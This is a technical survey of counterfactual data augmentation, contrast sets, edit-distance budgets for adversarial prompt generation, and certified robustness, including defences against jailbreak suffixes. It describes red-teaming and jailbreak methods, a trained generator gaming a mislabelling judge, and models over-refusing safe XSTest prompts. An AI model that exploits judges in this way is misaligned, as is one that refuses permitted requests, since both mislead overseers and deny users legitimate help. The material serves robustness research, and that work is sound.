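People can also write the counterfactual edits. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. The resulting training set had 1,707 reviews, each paired with an edited version with the opposite sentiment.

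The pairs help a classifier ignore words that only tend to occur with one label. In the original reviews, "horror" is associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones, and simple classifiers rely on both words. Workers who reverse a verdict have no reason to change the film's genre, so in the combined data "horror" appears about equally often with each label and stops being useful for prediction.

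Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half edited. Training on the mixed data raised BERT's accuracy on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp. Across five classifiers and three outside datasets, it gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the original film reviews, it lowered BERT's accuracy slightly, from 90.2% to 88.5%.

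Contrast sets use similar edits for testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define a contrast set as a sample from the texts near x, each with its own correct label:

$$C(x) \subset \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

The label y′ usually differs from the label of x. In practice, experts wrote the edits without consulting a model and judged by eye whether each edit was small enough. The measure of success is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

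Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. A BERT sentiment classifier scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, with a consistency of 77.8%. On DROP, whose questions require arithmetic over a paragraph, the best available type of model fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. People tested on four of the datasets found the edited examples only slightly harder. A contrast set can reveal errors near an example but can't rule them out, because nobody can label every nearby text.

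### Why a narrow range of edits fails

Counterfactual data worked less well for natural language inference, even though it came from the same project as the film reviews. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 1,700 original examples and enough edited ones to make 8,300 in total. This model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples when tested on sentence pairs from other kinds of writing, and it did worse on pairs with an added negation. The edited data contained only about 70% as many distinct two- to four-word sequences as the ordinary data.

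Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the failure to the narrow range of features that people edit. In their example, a premise describes two children eating pizza, and the sentence to judge says that two children are eating something. An editor reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word then appears once with each label, so a word-counting classifier gives all of those words zero weight. Ignoring a word like "horror" is useful in film reviews, but here the classifier also learns to ignore "two" and will fail when a test example changes it to "three".

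They prove a version of this for a linear model whose deciding features have a total strength of 1. If the edits change only some of these features, with mean vector μ_r1, the model does worse than one trained without any edits when:

$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

The edits do more harm than good if they cover less than about three-quarters of the deciding signal. The exact threshold depends on simplifying assumptions, including equal variance for all features.

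Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on one type of edit at a time, with 1,400 examples in each training set. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Quantifiers | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
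| Phrase replacements | 76.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but reduced it by 14 points on negations. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, reduced accuracy on other types of edit the least. When Joshi and He included more types of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on a separate dataset rose.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Contradiction was already the most common label for ordinary examples in which the sentence to judge contained a word such as "not", and the edits raised its share. This may explain the poor result on negation that Huang and colleagues found.

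Film reviews may have suffered less because they are long and there are many ways to edit them to reverse the verdict. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the same review to two workers, the positions they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by less in the longest reviews.

### Making the edits more varied

Allowing larger edits is one way to cover more features. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews that still resembled the originals. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification, and in some settings they worked better than edits written by people.

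Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, used real text to give a language model ideas for edits. Their method has three steps.

1. A trained search model looks through millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but suggest the opposite label.
2. The method extracts keywords from these sentences.
3. GPT-3 edits the original to reverse its label, using the keywords.

They added 1,700 of these edits to a large set of film reviews and trained a DeBERTa classifier. Its accuracy on SST2, another set of film reviews, rose from 84.6% to 90.8%. Edits by GPT-3 without the search raised it to 88.4%, and the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues raised it to 88.2%. On HANS, an inference test designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words, CORE raised accuracy from 68.2% to 72.6%, while GPT-3 alone lowered it to 64.4%. GPT-3 alone used negation about twice as often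 as CORE, which fits Joshi and He's explanation. However, human edits did best on the contrast set for film reviews, with 86.7% against CORE's 84.6%.

### Paired prompts for policies

A counterfactual edit may change whether a policy should answer at all. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones by minimal edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". The policy should not refuse the safe prompts, but the paper doesn't prescribe exact responses to them. The unsafe prompts help identify policies that do well on the safe ones by answering everything.

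In 2023, Llama-2-70b-chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It often identified a question as being about a video game but still refused. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, and an early Mistral model fully refused 0.8% but also complied with very unsafe requests. These models are old, but their errors show why the target matters. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning the models reacted too strongly to particular words.

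Adversarial training with refusals as the only target, as in the AdvPrompter experiment, could easily make this worse, because "kill" may appear only in prompts the policy should refuse. Adding safe counterparts would weaken the association between "kill" and refusal, just as the edited reviews did for "horror". But the counterparts would need to vary more than the object of the verb, or the policy might not learn to use other features that should decide the answer, such as the user's purpose.

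### Reward models trained on their own failures

Many developers train policies with a reward model, which scores responses according to human preferences. If the reward model is wrong, the policy learns from the wrong target. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to find its errors. Its edits change the response instead of the prompt.

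The training data contain a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ for each prompt. REFORM looks for a variant y′₊ that is still good but scores too low, or a variant y′₋ that is still bad but scores too high:

$$r(x, y'_+) < r(x, y_-) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x, y_+) < r(x, y'_-)$$

To find good responses that the reward model scores too low, a policy trained to write good responses proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks those that lower the reward. To find bad responses that the model scores too high, a policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the tokens, and the search picks those that raise the reward. Each variant is labeled good or bad according to which policy wrote it. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept those that the reward model misjudged, and trained a new reward model on the original and added pairs.

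The new reward models performed better on average when another language model padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on 512 unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% (three pairs) on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% (nine pairs) on another.

The inherited labels can be wrong. A reward model is often right, so a search for low-scoring responses will also find some that deserve low scores, even if a good policy proposed every token. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to assess how often the variants kept their intended class. They trained on the variants without new human labels, but suggest collecting such labels to improve the data.

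### Errors in the target

Dixit and colleagues checked samples of CORE's edits by hand and found that 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the inference examples had the wrong label. Accuracy still improved, perhaps because the edits were a small part of the training data. For film reviews, the wrong labels made up about 3% of the training set.

Adversarial training is more sensitive to labelling errors because it selects examples with a high loss. Suppose a judge chooses between "answer" and "refuse" and gives the wrong target for 2% of edited prompts, while the policy makes the wrong choice on 1%. If these errors are independent, only the judge is wrong on 1.98% of the prompts, and only the policy is wrong on 0.98%. Both cases look like policy failures, so about two-thirds of the apparent failures are labelling errors. If the policy improves until it is wrong on only 0.1% of prompts, that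 share rises to about 95%.

A trained generator could make this problem worse, because it gets the same reward when the judge wrongly records a failure as when the policy actually fails. It would learn to write more prompts that the judge mislabels. Training on them would teach the policy the judge's mistakes, and the policy's measured failure rate could fall even as its behaviour got worse. A generator could exploit the keyword check that misjudged AdvPrompter's cyberbullying suffix in this way.

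A change in a model's prediction doesn't show that an edit changed the correct answer. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model revise an edit until a classifier predicts the desired new label. When Llama 3.3 70B edited film reviews using its own written comments as feedback, 99.6% of the edited reviews changed a BERT classifier's prediction. Training on edits from their method improved accuracy, including on counterfactual examples labelled by people. But if the prediction changes while the meaning stays the same, the edit is an ordinary adversarial example, and the new label is wrong.

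More capable models may make fewer such mistakes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit texts to change their own predictions. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the passages people had marked as evidence for the answer. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the edits changed the true label.

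Developers can make the target harder to exploit by using a separate judge that plays no part in the generator's reward. They can also reward the generator for preserving the intent of a prompt, as the self-play method Self-RedTeam does, or discard edits on which several judges disagree. Human checks are still useful for difficult cases. For their inference data, Kaushik and colleagues had three workers check each label at $0.15 per check and discarded about 9% of the data. At that price, checking 10,000 edits three times each would cost $4,500. Developers who can't afford to check every edit could start with those that have the highest loss, where labelling errors are likely to be most common.

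## How edit-distance budgets are defined, enforced and certified

Developers can limit how far a generator may change a prompt by setting an edit-distance budget. The edit distance between two texts is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. A budget of e defines this perturbation set:

$$S(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le e\}$$

The set of allowed prompts serves the same purpose as the small ball around an image, and a program can check exactly whether an edited prompt belongs to it.

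### Computing the distance

Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of one text and the first j symbols of the other. Turning i symbols into an empty text takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. The other values follow from a recurrence:

$$D(i,j) = \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j-1) & \text{if } x_i = x'_j \\ 1 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

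The three terms in the minimum stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses an equivalent rule that starts from the front of the texts. This table applies the recurrence to "form" and "from".

| | – | f | r | o | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
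| o | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance is 2, the number in the bottom right corner. A typist who swaps two neighbouring letters makes one slip, but it counts as two edits.

### Characters, words and tokens

The symbols can be characters, words or tokens, and the same edit may cost very different amounts in each.

| Edit | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|
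| "with" becomes "without" | 3 | 1 |
| "kill" becomes "start" | 5 | 1 |
| "a part" becomes "apart" | 1 | 2 |
| One misspelt letter in each of 12 words | 12 | 12 |

A budget of one word lets the generator swap any word for any other, including one that reverses the meaning. A budget of three characters rules out most of those swaps but allows three typos.

Token counts are less predictable. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an extra space can change how a tokenizer splits a text. One character edit may therefore amount to several token edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by counting words separated by spaces, whatever tokens the classifier reads.

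Some budgets allow only substitutions and limit the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Hamming distance can't measure the change when a generator puts "please" at the front of a prompt, which edit distance counts as a single insertion.

### Fixed and proportional budgets

A fixed budget of three words covers a quarter of a 12-word question but only 1% of a 300-word email. A proportional budget allows edits to a fixed share ρ of a text's n words, rounded down to e = ⌊ρn⌋. A 5% budget therefore allows no edits to the question and 15 to the email, which is enough to insert a new instruction.

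Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, report a distance ratio, calculated by dividing the edit distance by the combined length of both texts and subtracting the result from 1. For two texts of equal length, a ratio of 90% therefore means that a fifth of the characters changed, not a tenth.

Neither kind of budget suits generators that append text. To include AdvPrompter's 30-token suffixes, a budget would have to allow 30 insertions. The edit distance between two texts never exceeds the length of the longer one, so if the original request has 30 tokens or fewer, that budget also admits every text of up to 30 tokens.

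### How many texts a budget contains

With substitutions only, a text of n words has this many variants at distance exactly e, where V is the size of the vocabulary:

$$\binom{n}{e}(V-1)^e$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose e positions, and the second counts the ways to fill them with different words. A 12-word prompt with a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 360,000 variants at distance 1, 59 billion at distance 2 and 6 × 10¹⁵ at distance 3. Testing every distance-2 variant of one prompt at 1,000 per second would take nearly two years. If 1,000 of those variants made the policy fail, random sampling would need about 59 million attempts, on average, to find one.

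Character edits produce fewer variants. A 60-character prompt has about 16 million variants at distance 2 if each character can become any of 94 others. Restricting the replacements shrinks the set much further. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed each character in a film review to be replaced only by one neighbouring character on the keyboard. The largest set then contained 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with up to two and 1,436,026 with up to three. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character edit, including insertions and deletions, the largest set for film reviews grew to 33,742 at distance 1.

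### Keeping a generator within the budget

The simplest method is to measure the edit distance of each proposal and reject any that exceed a limit. Struppek and colleagues instructed chat models to edit 643 hateful posts to evade a BERT classifier. In some runs, they rejected any proposal that changed more than 10 characters in one step and asked the model to try again. The distances in the table are averages over successful edits.

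| Generator | Success without limit | Success with limit | Distance without limit | Distance with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 69.8% | 26.8 | 14.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 90.5% | 76.8% | 27.7 | 16.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 96.7% | 45.4% | 55.3 | 14.3 |

OpenChat lost the most because it sometimes rewrote whole sentences, occasionally reversing their meaning. Rejecting edits doesn't train a model to make smaller ones, so a generator that rewrites whole sentences wastes many proposals. The average distances also exceed 10 because the limit applied to each step, and a post could go through up to 50 steps. To enforce a budget on the final text, a developer has to measure its distance from the original prompt.

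A developer can avoid rejections by fixing the number of editable positions, as RL-ATTACK does with its three marked tokens. However, the generator then can't insert or delete anything, and if the marking rule picks the wrong tokens, it can't make a better edit elsewhere.

The third method subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward, giving r(x′) − λd(x, x′). A generator trained with policy gradients can use the exact distance, but one that learns from the target's gradients needs a differentiable estimate, because edit distance changes only in whole steps.

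The estimate in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* comes from a neural network that turns each text into a vector and predicts the number of word edits from the two vectors and the absolute difference between them. The network's training data were about two million pairs of texts, made by modifying real ones. The generator then minimises this loss:

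$$L = \beta\big(1 - \mathrm{DL}(x, x')\big)^2 - \log\big(1 - C_y(x')\big)$$

DL is the estimated distance, C_y is a substitute classifier's probability for the correct label, and β sets the weight of the distance. The first term is smallest at one edit. It equals β for zero or two edits and 4β for three. The generator still makes three edits when they lower the second term enough. In one example, it changed "what is the difference between a median and a mean" to "what is the novel between a bachelor and a play".

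The network's distance estimate may be wrong for texts unlike the training pairs, and a generator that minimises it could increasingly produce texts whose distance the network underestimates. To limit the effect of these errors, the attack computes the true word error rate at the end and returns the edit with the lowest rate among those that fool the substitute classifier.

### Sampling edits by distance

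A developer can also draw edits from a fixed distribution that favours short distances. Ke, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ARAML*, used this approach to train a model to write fluent text, where policy gradients had been unstable. Their sampler first draws a distance e, then picks e positions at random, and finally uses a language model to choose the new words. For a text of m words, the probability of distance e is:

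$$P(e) \propto e^{-e/\tau}\binom{m}{e}(V-1)^e$$

Each individual text gets a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the original, and the temperature τ controls how quickly it falls. At τ = 0.85, the value Ke and colleagues used for image captions, each further edit multiplies the weight by 0.31.

The number of texts grows much faster than that. With their vocabulary of 4,839 words, a 12-word caption has 58,056 variants at distance 1. The formula amounts to changing each word independently with probability 99.9%, so a sampler that followed it exactly would replace nearly the whole caption, defeating the aim of staying close to real text. To average one edit per caption, τ must be about 0.09. Without the count in the formula, a temperature of 0.85 would leave 69% of captions unchanged and make one edit to another 21%. Users of such a sampler should therefore check the distances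 it actually produces.

### How limits and penalties change the generator's behaviour

Under a hard limit, edits within the budget carry no penalty, so nothing discourages a generator from making three edits instead of one if three work slightly better. If each edit is penalized, the generator makes another only when the gain exceeds the added penalty. The table gives invented probabilities that the policy fails under the most effective edit at each distance.

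| Number of edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Reward with a penalty of 0.15 per edit | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reward with a penalty of 0.10 per edit | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A generator with a hard limit of three makes three edits. A generator with a constant penalty λ instead of a limit makes two edits when λ is 0.15 and four when λ is 0.10. No value of λ makes three edits the best choice here, so a developer who wants training examples at that distance can't get them by tuning λ.

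The penalty's effect also changes during training. If the policy improves so that all the chances of failure fall by half, the generator with the 0.15 penalty does best with a single edit. Inputs with more edits disappear from its training data, although the policy still fails on 47.5% of attempts with four edits. The generator with the hard limit continues to make three edits. If the policy had instead learned to handle only inputs with few edits, the penalty could have pushed the generator towards making more.

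A hard limit keeps the perturbation set the same throughout training, which makes the resulting robustness easier to state. A penalty on edit distance adapts to each prompt and discourages needless changes, but it sets no maximum. Developers can combine the two by rejecting perturbations that exceed the budget and applying a small penalty to those within it.

### Proving robustness with interval bounds

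If a generator fails to find a harmful edit, one may still exist. A certificate rules out such edits within distance r of a particular input by proving that the classifier gives the same answer for every text in that range. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof works. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r.

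Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each number inside a network can take. For example, if a lies between 1 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between 1 and 4. The method starts with a region that contains the embeddings of all allowed variants and calculates these ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed variant can change the answer.

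The ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, a − a always equals 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. To keep the bounds useful, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained the network on both the ordinary loss and one computed from the worst scores within the ranges.

They compared this with other training methods on a small convolutional network that classified film reviews. Their test allowed up to three keyboard typos, few enough to check every variant.

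| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the damage from the attack used in training, but most reviews still had a variant that fooled the classifier. Synonym substitutions allowed far fewer variants than typos, and with them adversarial training did almost as well as interval bounds (74.6% against 76.5%). A weak search evidently matters much more when the budget allows more variants.

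Interval bounds cover only substitutions, because insertions and deletions change the length of the input. The bounds also become looser with every layer, and these networks had only a few.

### Lipschitz bounds for insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify the full edit distance by limiting how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a competing one. They calculate a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that:

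$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le G\, d(x, x')$$

The predicted label can't switch to the competing label within ⌊g(x)/G⌋ edits. If the margin g(x) is 2.7 and G is 1, the certified radius is 2. The input's overall certified radius is the smallest radius over all competing labels.

G limits how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs, and is calculated by multiplying together the same kind of bound for each layer. On film reviews, one network with ordinary training reached 89.0% accuracy, but its G was 2,850 and its certified accuracy was zero. The method therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

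Their method, LipsLev, certified 38.8% of news articles at an edit distance of one character and 13.9% at two. Accuracy on unaltered articles was 74.8%. Checking every variant at distance 1 showed that the network was robust on 62.1% of articles, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the robust cases. The method took about a hundredth of a second per article, compared with 29 seconds for the full check. On film reviews from SST-2, certified accuracy never exceeded 18.7% at distance 1 or 1.8% at distance 2.

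The networks had a single convolutional layer and read one character at a time. Standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Their tokenizers add another difficulty because changing one character can alter several tokens.

### Random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies edit-distance robustness without analysing the classifier's internals. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each symbol in each copy with probability p, and takes a vote over the classifier's outputs. The classifier is trained on similarly shortened inputs so that it can handle these copies.

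Suppose an attacker has substituted r symbols. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original. The attacker can influence only the other copies. If the original input's label receives a share μ of the votes, its share after the attack is therefore at least:

$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

The same bound holds for insertions and deletions, where the proof uses the longest common subsequence of the two texts. With two possible labels and a simple majority vote, the classifier's answer stays the same as long as the bound is above one half. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.99, the bound is 0.52 for six edits and 0.47 for seven, so the certified radius is 6. In practice, the method estimates μ from a sample, and the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

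On malware detection, RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. With the deletion probability p at 99.5%, accuracy on one set of unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without deletion. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and the median radius as a share of file size was only 0.06%.

Certifying a larger radius requires deleting more of the text, because pʳ must exceed one half even when the vote is unanimous. To certify changes to 10% of a text, the method can keep only about seven words on average, whether the text has 100 words or 1,000. To certify two edits to a 12-word prompt, it must keep fewer than four words per copy on average. A classifier may still recognise a long spam email from a few words, but it will often misclassify a short request.

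*CERT-ED* extends the method to several labels and applies it to RoBERTa, a transformer. Its radii count words.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
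| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Film reviews did worse than spam of a similar length, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide a review's sentiment. On SatNews, the median certificate covers at least 10⁵⁴ texts. Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, 1,000 to predict the label and 4,000 to establish the radius.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts. For a text of n words, its basic method deletes each word with probability 1 − k/n, subject to a minimum rate, so about k words remain regardless of length. This method and a version that tunes k for different lengths increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over fixed-rate deletion and word masking, while reducing ordinary accuracy by 0 to 2 points. The paper describes edit distance as a syntactic surrogate for attacks that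 preserve meaning.

### Certificates for large language models

Random perturbation can also protect a large language model, because it requires only the model's outputs. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the formal version of its certificate. If each of N copies independently avoids a jailbreak with probability α, the chance that at least half do so is:

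$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For 11 copies and an α of 0.7, this is 92%. But α is hard to know. The certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always stops working once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on token-search and rewriting attacks and found that success decays roughly exponentially with the number of changes, without dropping abruptly to zero. The paper's replacement certificate assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. Developers have to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover every edit within a given distance.

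Chen, Wei and colleagues certify a safety detector, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless, against all substitutions within a given distance. They make many copies of a harmful prompt, replace random tokens in each, and average the detector's scores. With GPT-4o as the detector, they certified an average of 2.02 substitutions on a set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded suffix. AdvPrompter's longest suffixes contain far more tokens than these certificates cover.

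Attack tests gave much more favourable results, suggesting more than 60% robustness against 20-token suffixes for defences that perturb their input at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues think that the randomness hindered the attacks' search, since 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. They also prove that no method that uses only the averaged score can certify more than theirs, so larger radii would require more information about the detector. In principle, the same mathematics could certify a policy's full responses, but they consider this difficult in practice.

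In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to Llama-3's decision to refuse or comply. They leave the system prompt intact, make many copies of the user's message with all but k of its N tokens hidden, and take a majority vote of the model's decisions on these copies. They also fine-tune the model to judge partly hidden messages. In their tests, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model retained 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests.

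The certificate itself has a flaw. Their algorithm accepts a radius R if the vote shares p_A and p_B of the two decisions satisfy:

$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2\binom{N-R}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Suppose each copy of a four-token message shows one token, and three of the four tokens lead to a refusal. The shares are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the right-hand side is 0 for R = 2, so the algorithm certifies two substitutions. But an attacker who replaces two of those three tokens can leave only one that leads to a refusal, and the majority then complies. To be valid, the condition needs a 2 instead of the first 1 on the right-hand side, which gives a smaller radius. The measured fall in attack success doesn't depend on this inequality, but it is evidence only about the attacks tested.

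## What an edit-distance budget does to realism and coverage

With a budget of two word edits, a generator can insert "not" into "The drug is safe for children", which reverses the meaning with one edit. It can't reword the sentence as "Children can take this drug safely", which keeps the meaning but requires six edits.

Raising the budget to 6 allows the rewording, but also every other text of up to six words, such as "Children must never take this drug".

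The budget affects the realism and coverage of the training data. Realism is how closely an edited prompt resembles something a real user or attacker would write. Coverage is the share of potential failure-causing inputs in deployment that the training perturbations represent.

### Four constraints on an edit

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the constraints on attack edits into four kinds. Edit distance measures only overlap, one of the four. Each edit in the table breaks a different constraint.

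| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it | Word distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as before | The drug is not safe for children | 1 |
| Grammar | The edit adds no grammatical errors | The drug are safe for children | 1 |
| Overlap | The text shares most of its words or letters with the original | Children can take this drug safely | 6 |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration | The medicament is safe for children | 1 |

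A budget of two words rejects only the edit that breaks the overlap constraint, which is also the most natural sentence of the four.

Which constraints matter depends on the threat. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't have to deceive a human reader either, so odd wording is realistic if it works. But the edited prompt must still make the same request, or a refusal may no longer be the correct response.

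### How people judge edited text

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Crowd workers rated how far they agreed that the attacks' changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the average of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum for a valid edit.

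Many earlier studies asked people how similar two texts were. That wording matters because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. Edit distance has the same weakness, since it also rates such pairs as similar.

According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of GeneticAttack's increased the number of errors in the text. In a separate test, people judged whether film reviews were real or computer-altered and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

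Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by adding the grammar checker and raising the minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the embeddings of the whole texts. Average scores for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews, and people spotted altered reviews only 58.8% of the time. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8% across five datasets.

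Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit raised the success rate to between 52.9% and 87.1%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points. Much of TextFooler's success had therefore come from poor synonyms. The classifiers may still have been vulnerable to larger rewordings that keep the meaning, which neither version of the attack could produce.

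Better edits did not make the adversarial examples more useful for training a robust classifier. From the same 9,595 film reviews, the original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and trained BERT from five random starts. The original attack's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, the strict version's raised it slightly, and neither set significantly changed robustness. They had generated all the examples before training began, so the classifier never trained on edits aimed at its updated version.

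A larger study confirmed that many edits look wrong to people. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 reviews, some of them altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. The participants agreed with the dataset's label for 88.8% of the original reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the edits added about 17 percentage points of disagreement. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals.

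People agreed with the label for 87.5% of the reviews altered by the best attack, but for only 55.4% of those altered by each of the two worst, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both of the worst attacks get their replacements from masked language models, which can replace "wonderful" with "terrible" because the two words often fit the same context. The word replacer that Chen and colleagues trained has another weakness, because it calculates the probabilities for each marked position from the original text alone. Two new words may therefore each fit the original sentence but not each other.

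### When small edits are realistic

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) restricts its edits to mistakes that people make at a keyboard, such as typing "Thr" for "The" by hitting the neighbouring key. Readers can usually correct such errors without noticing, so the right answer stays the same.

Even realistic rules can allow a huge number of texts. *Robust Encodings* (2020) allows one typo per word, made by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, and keeps the first and last letters fixed. Under these rules, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. Most of these misspell every word, which few real users would do, so a developer who wants realistic data should also limit the number of misspelt words.

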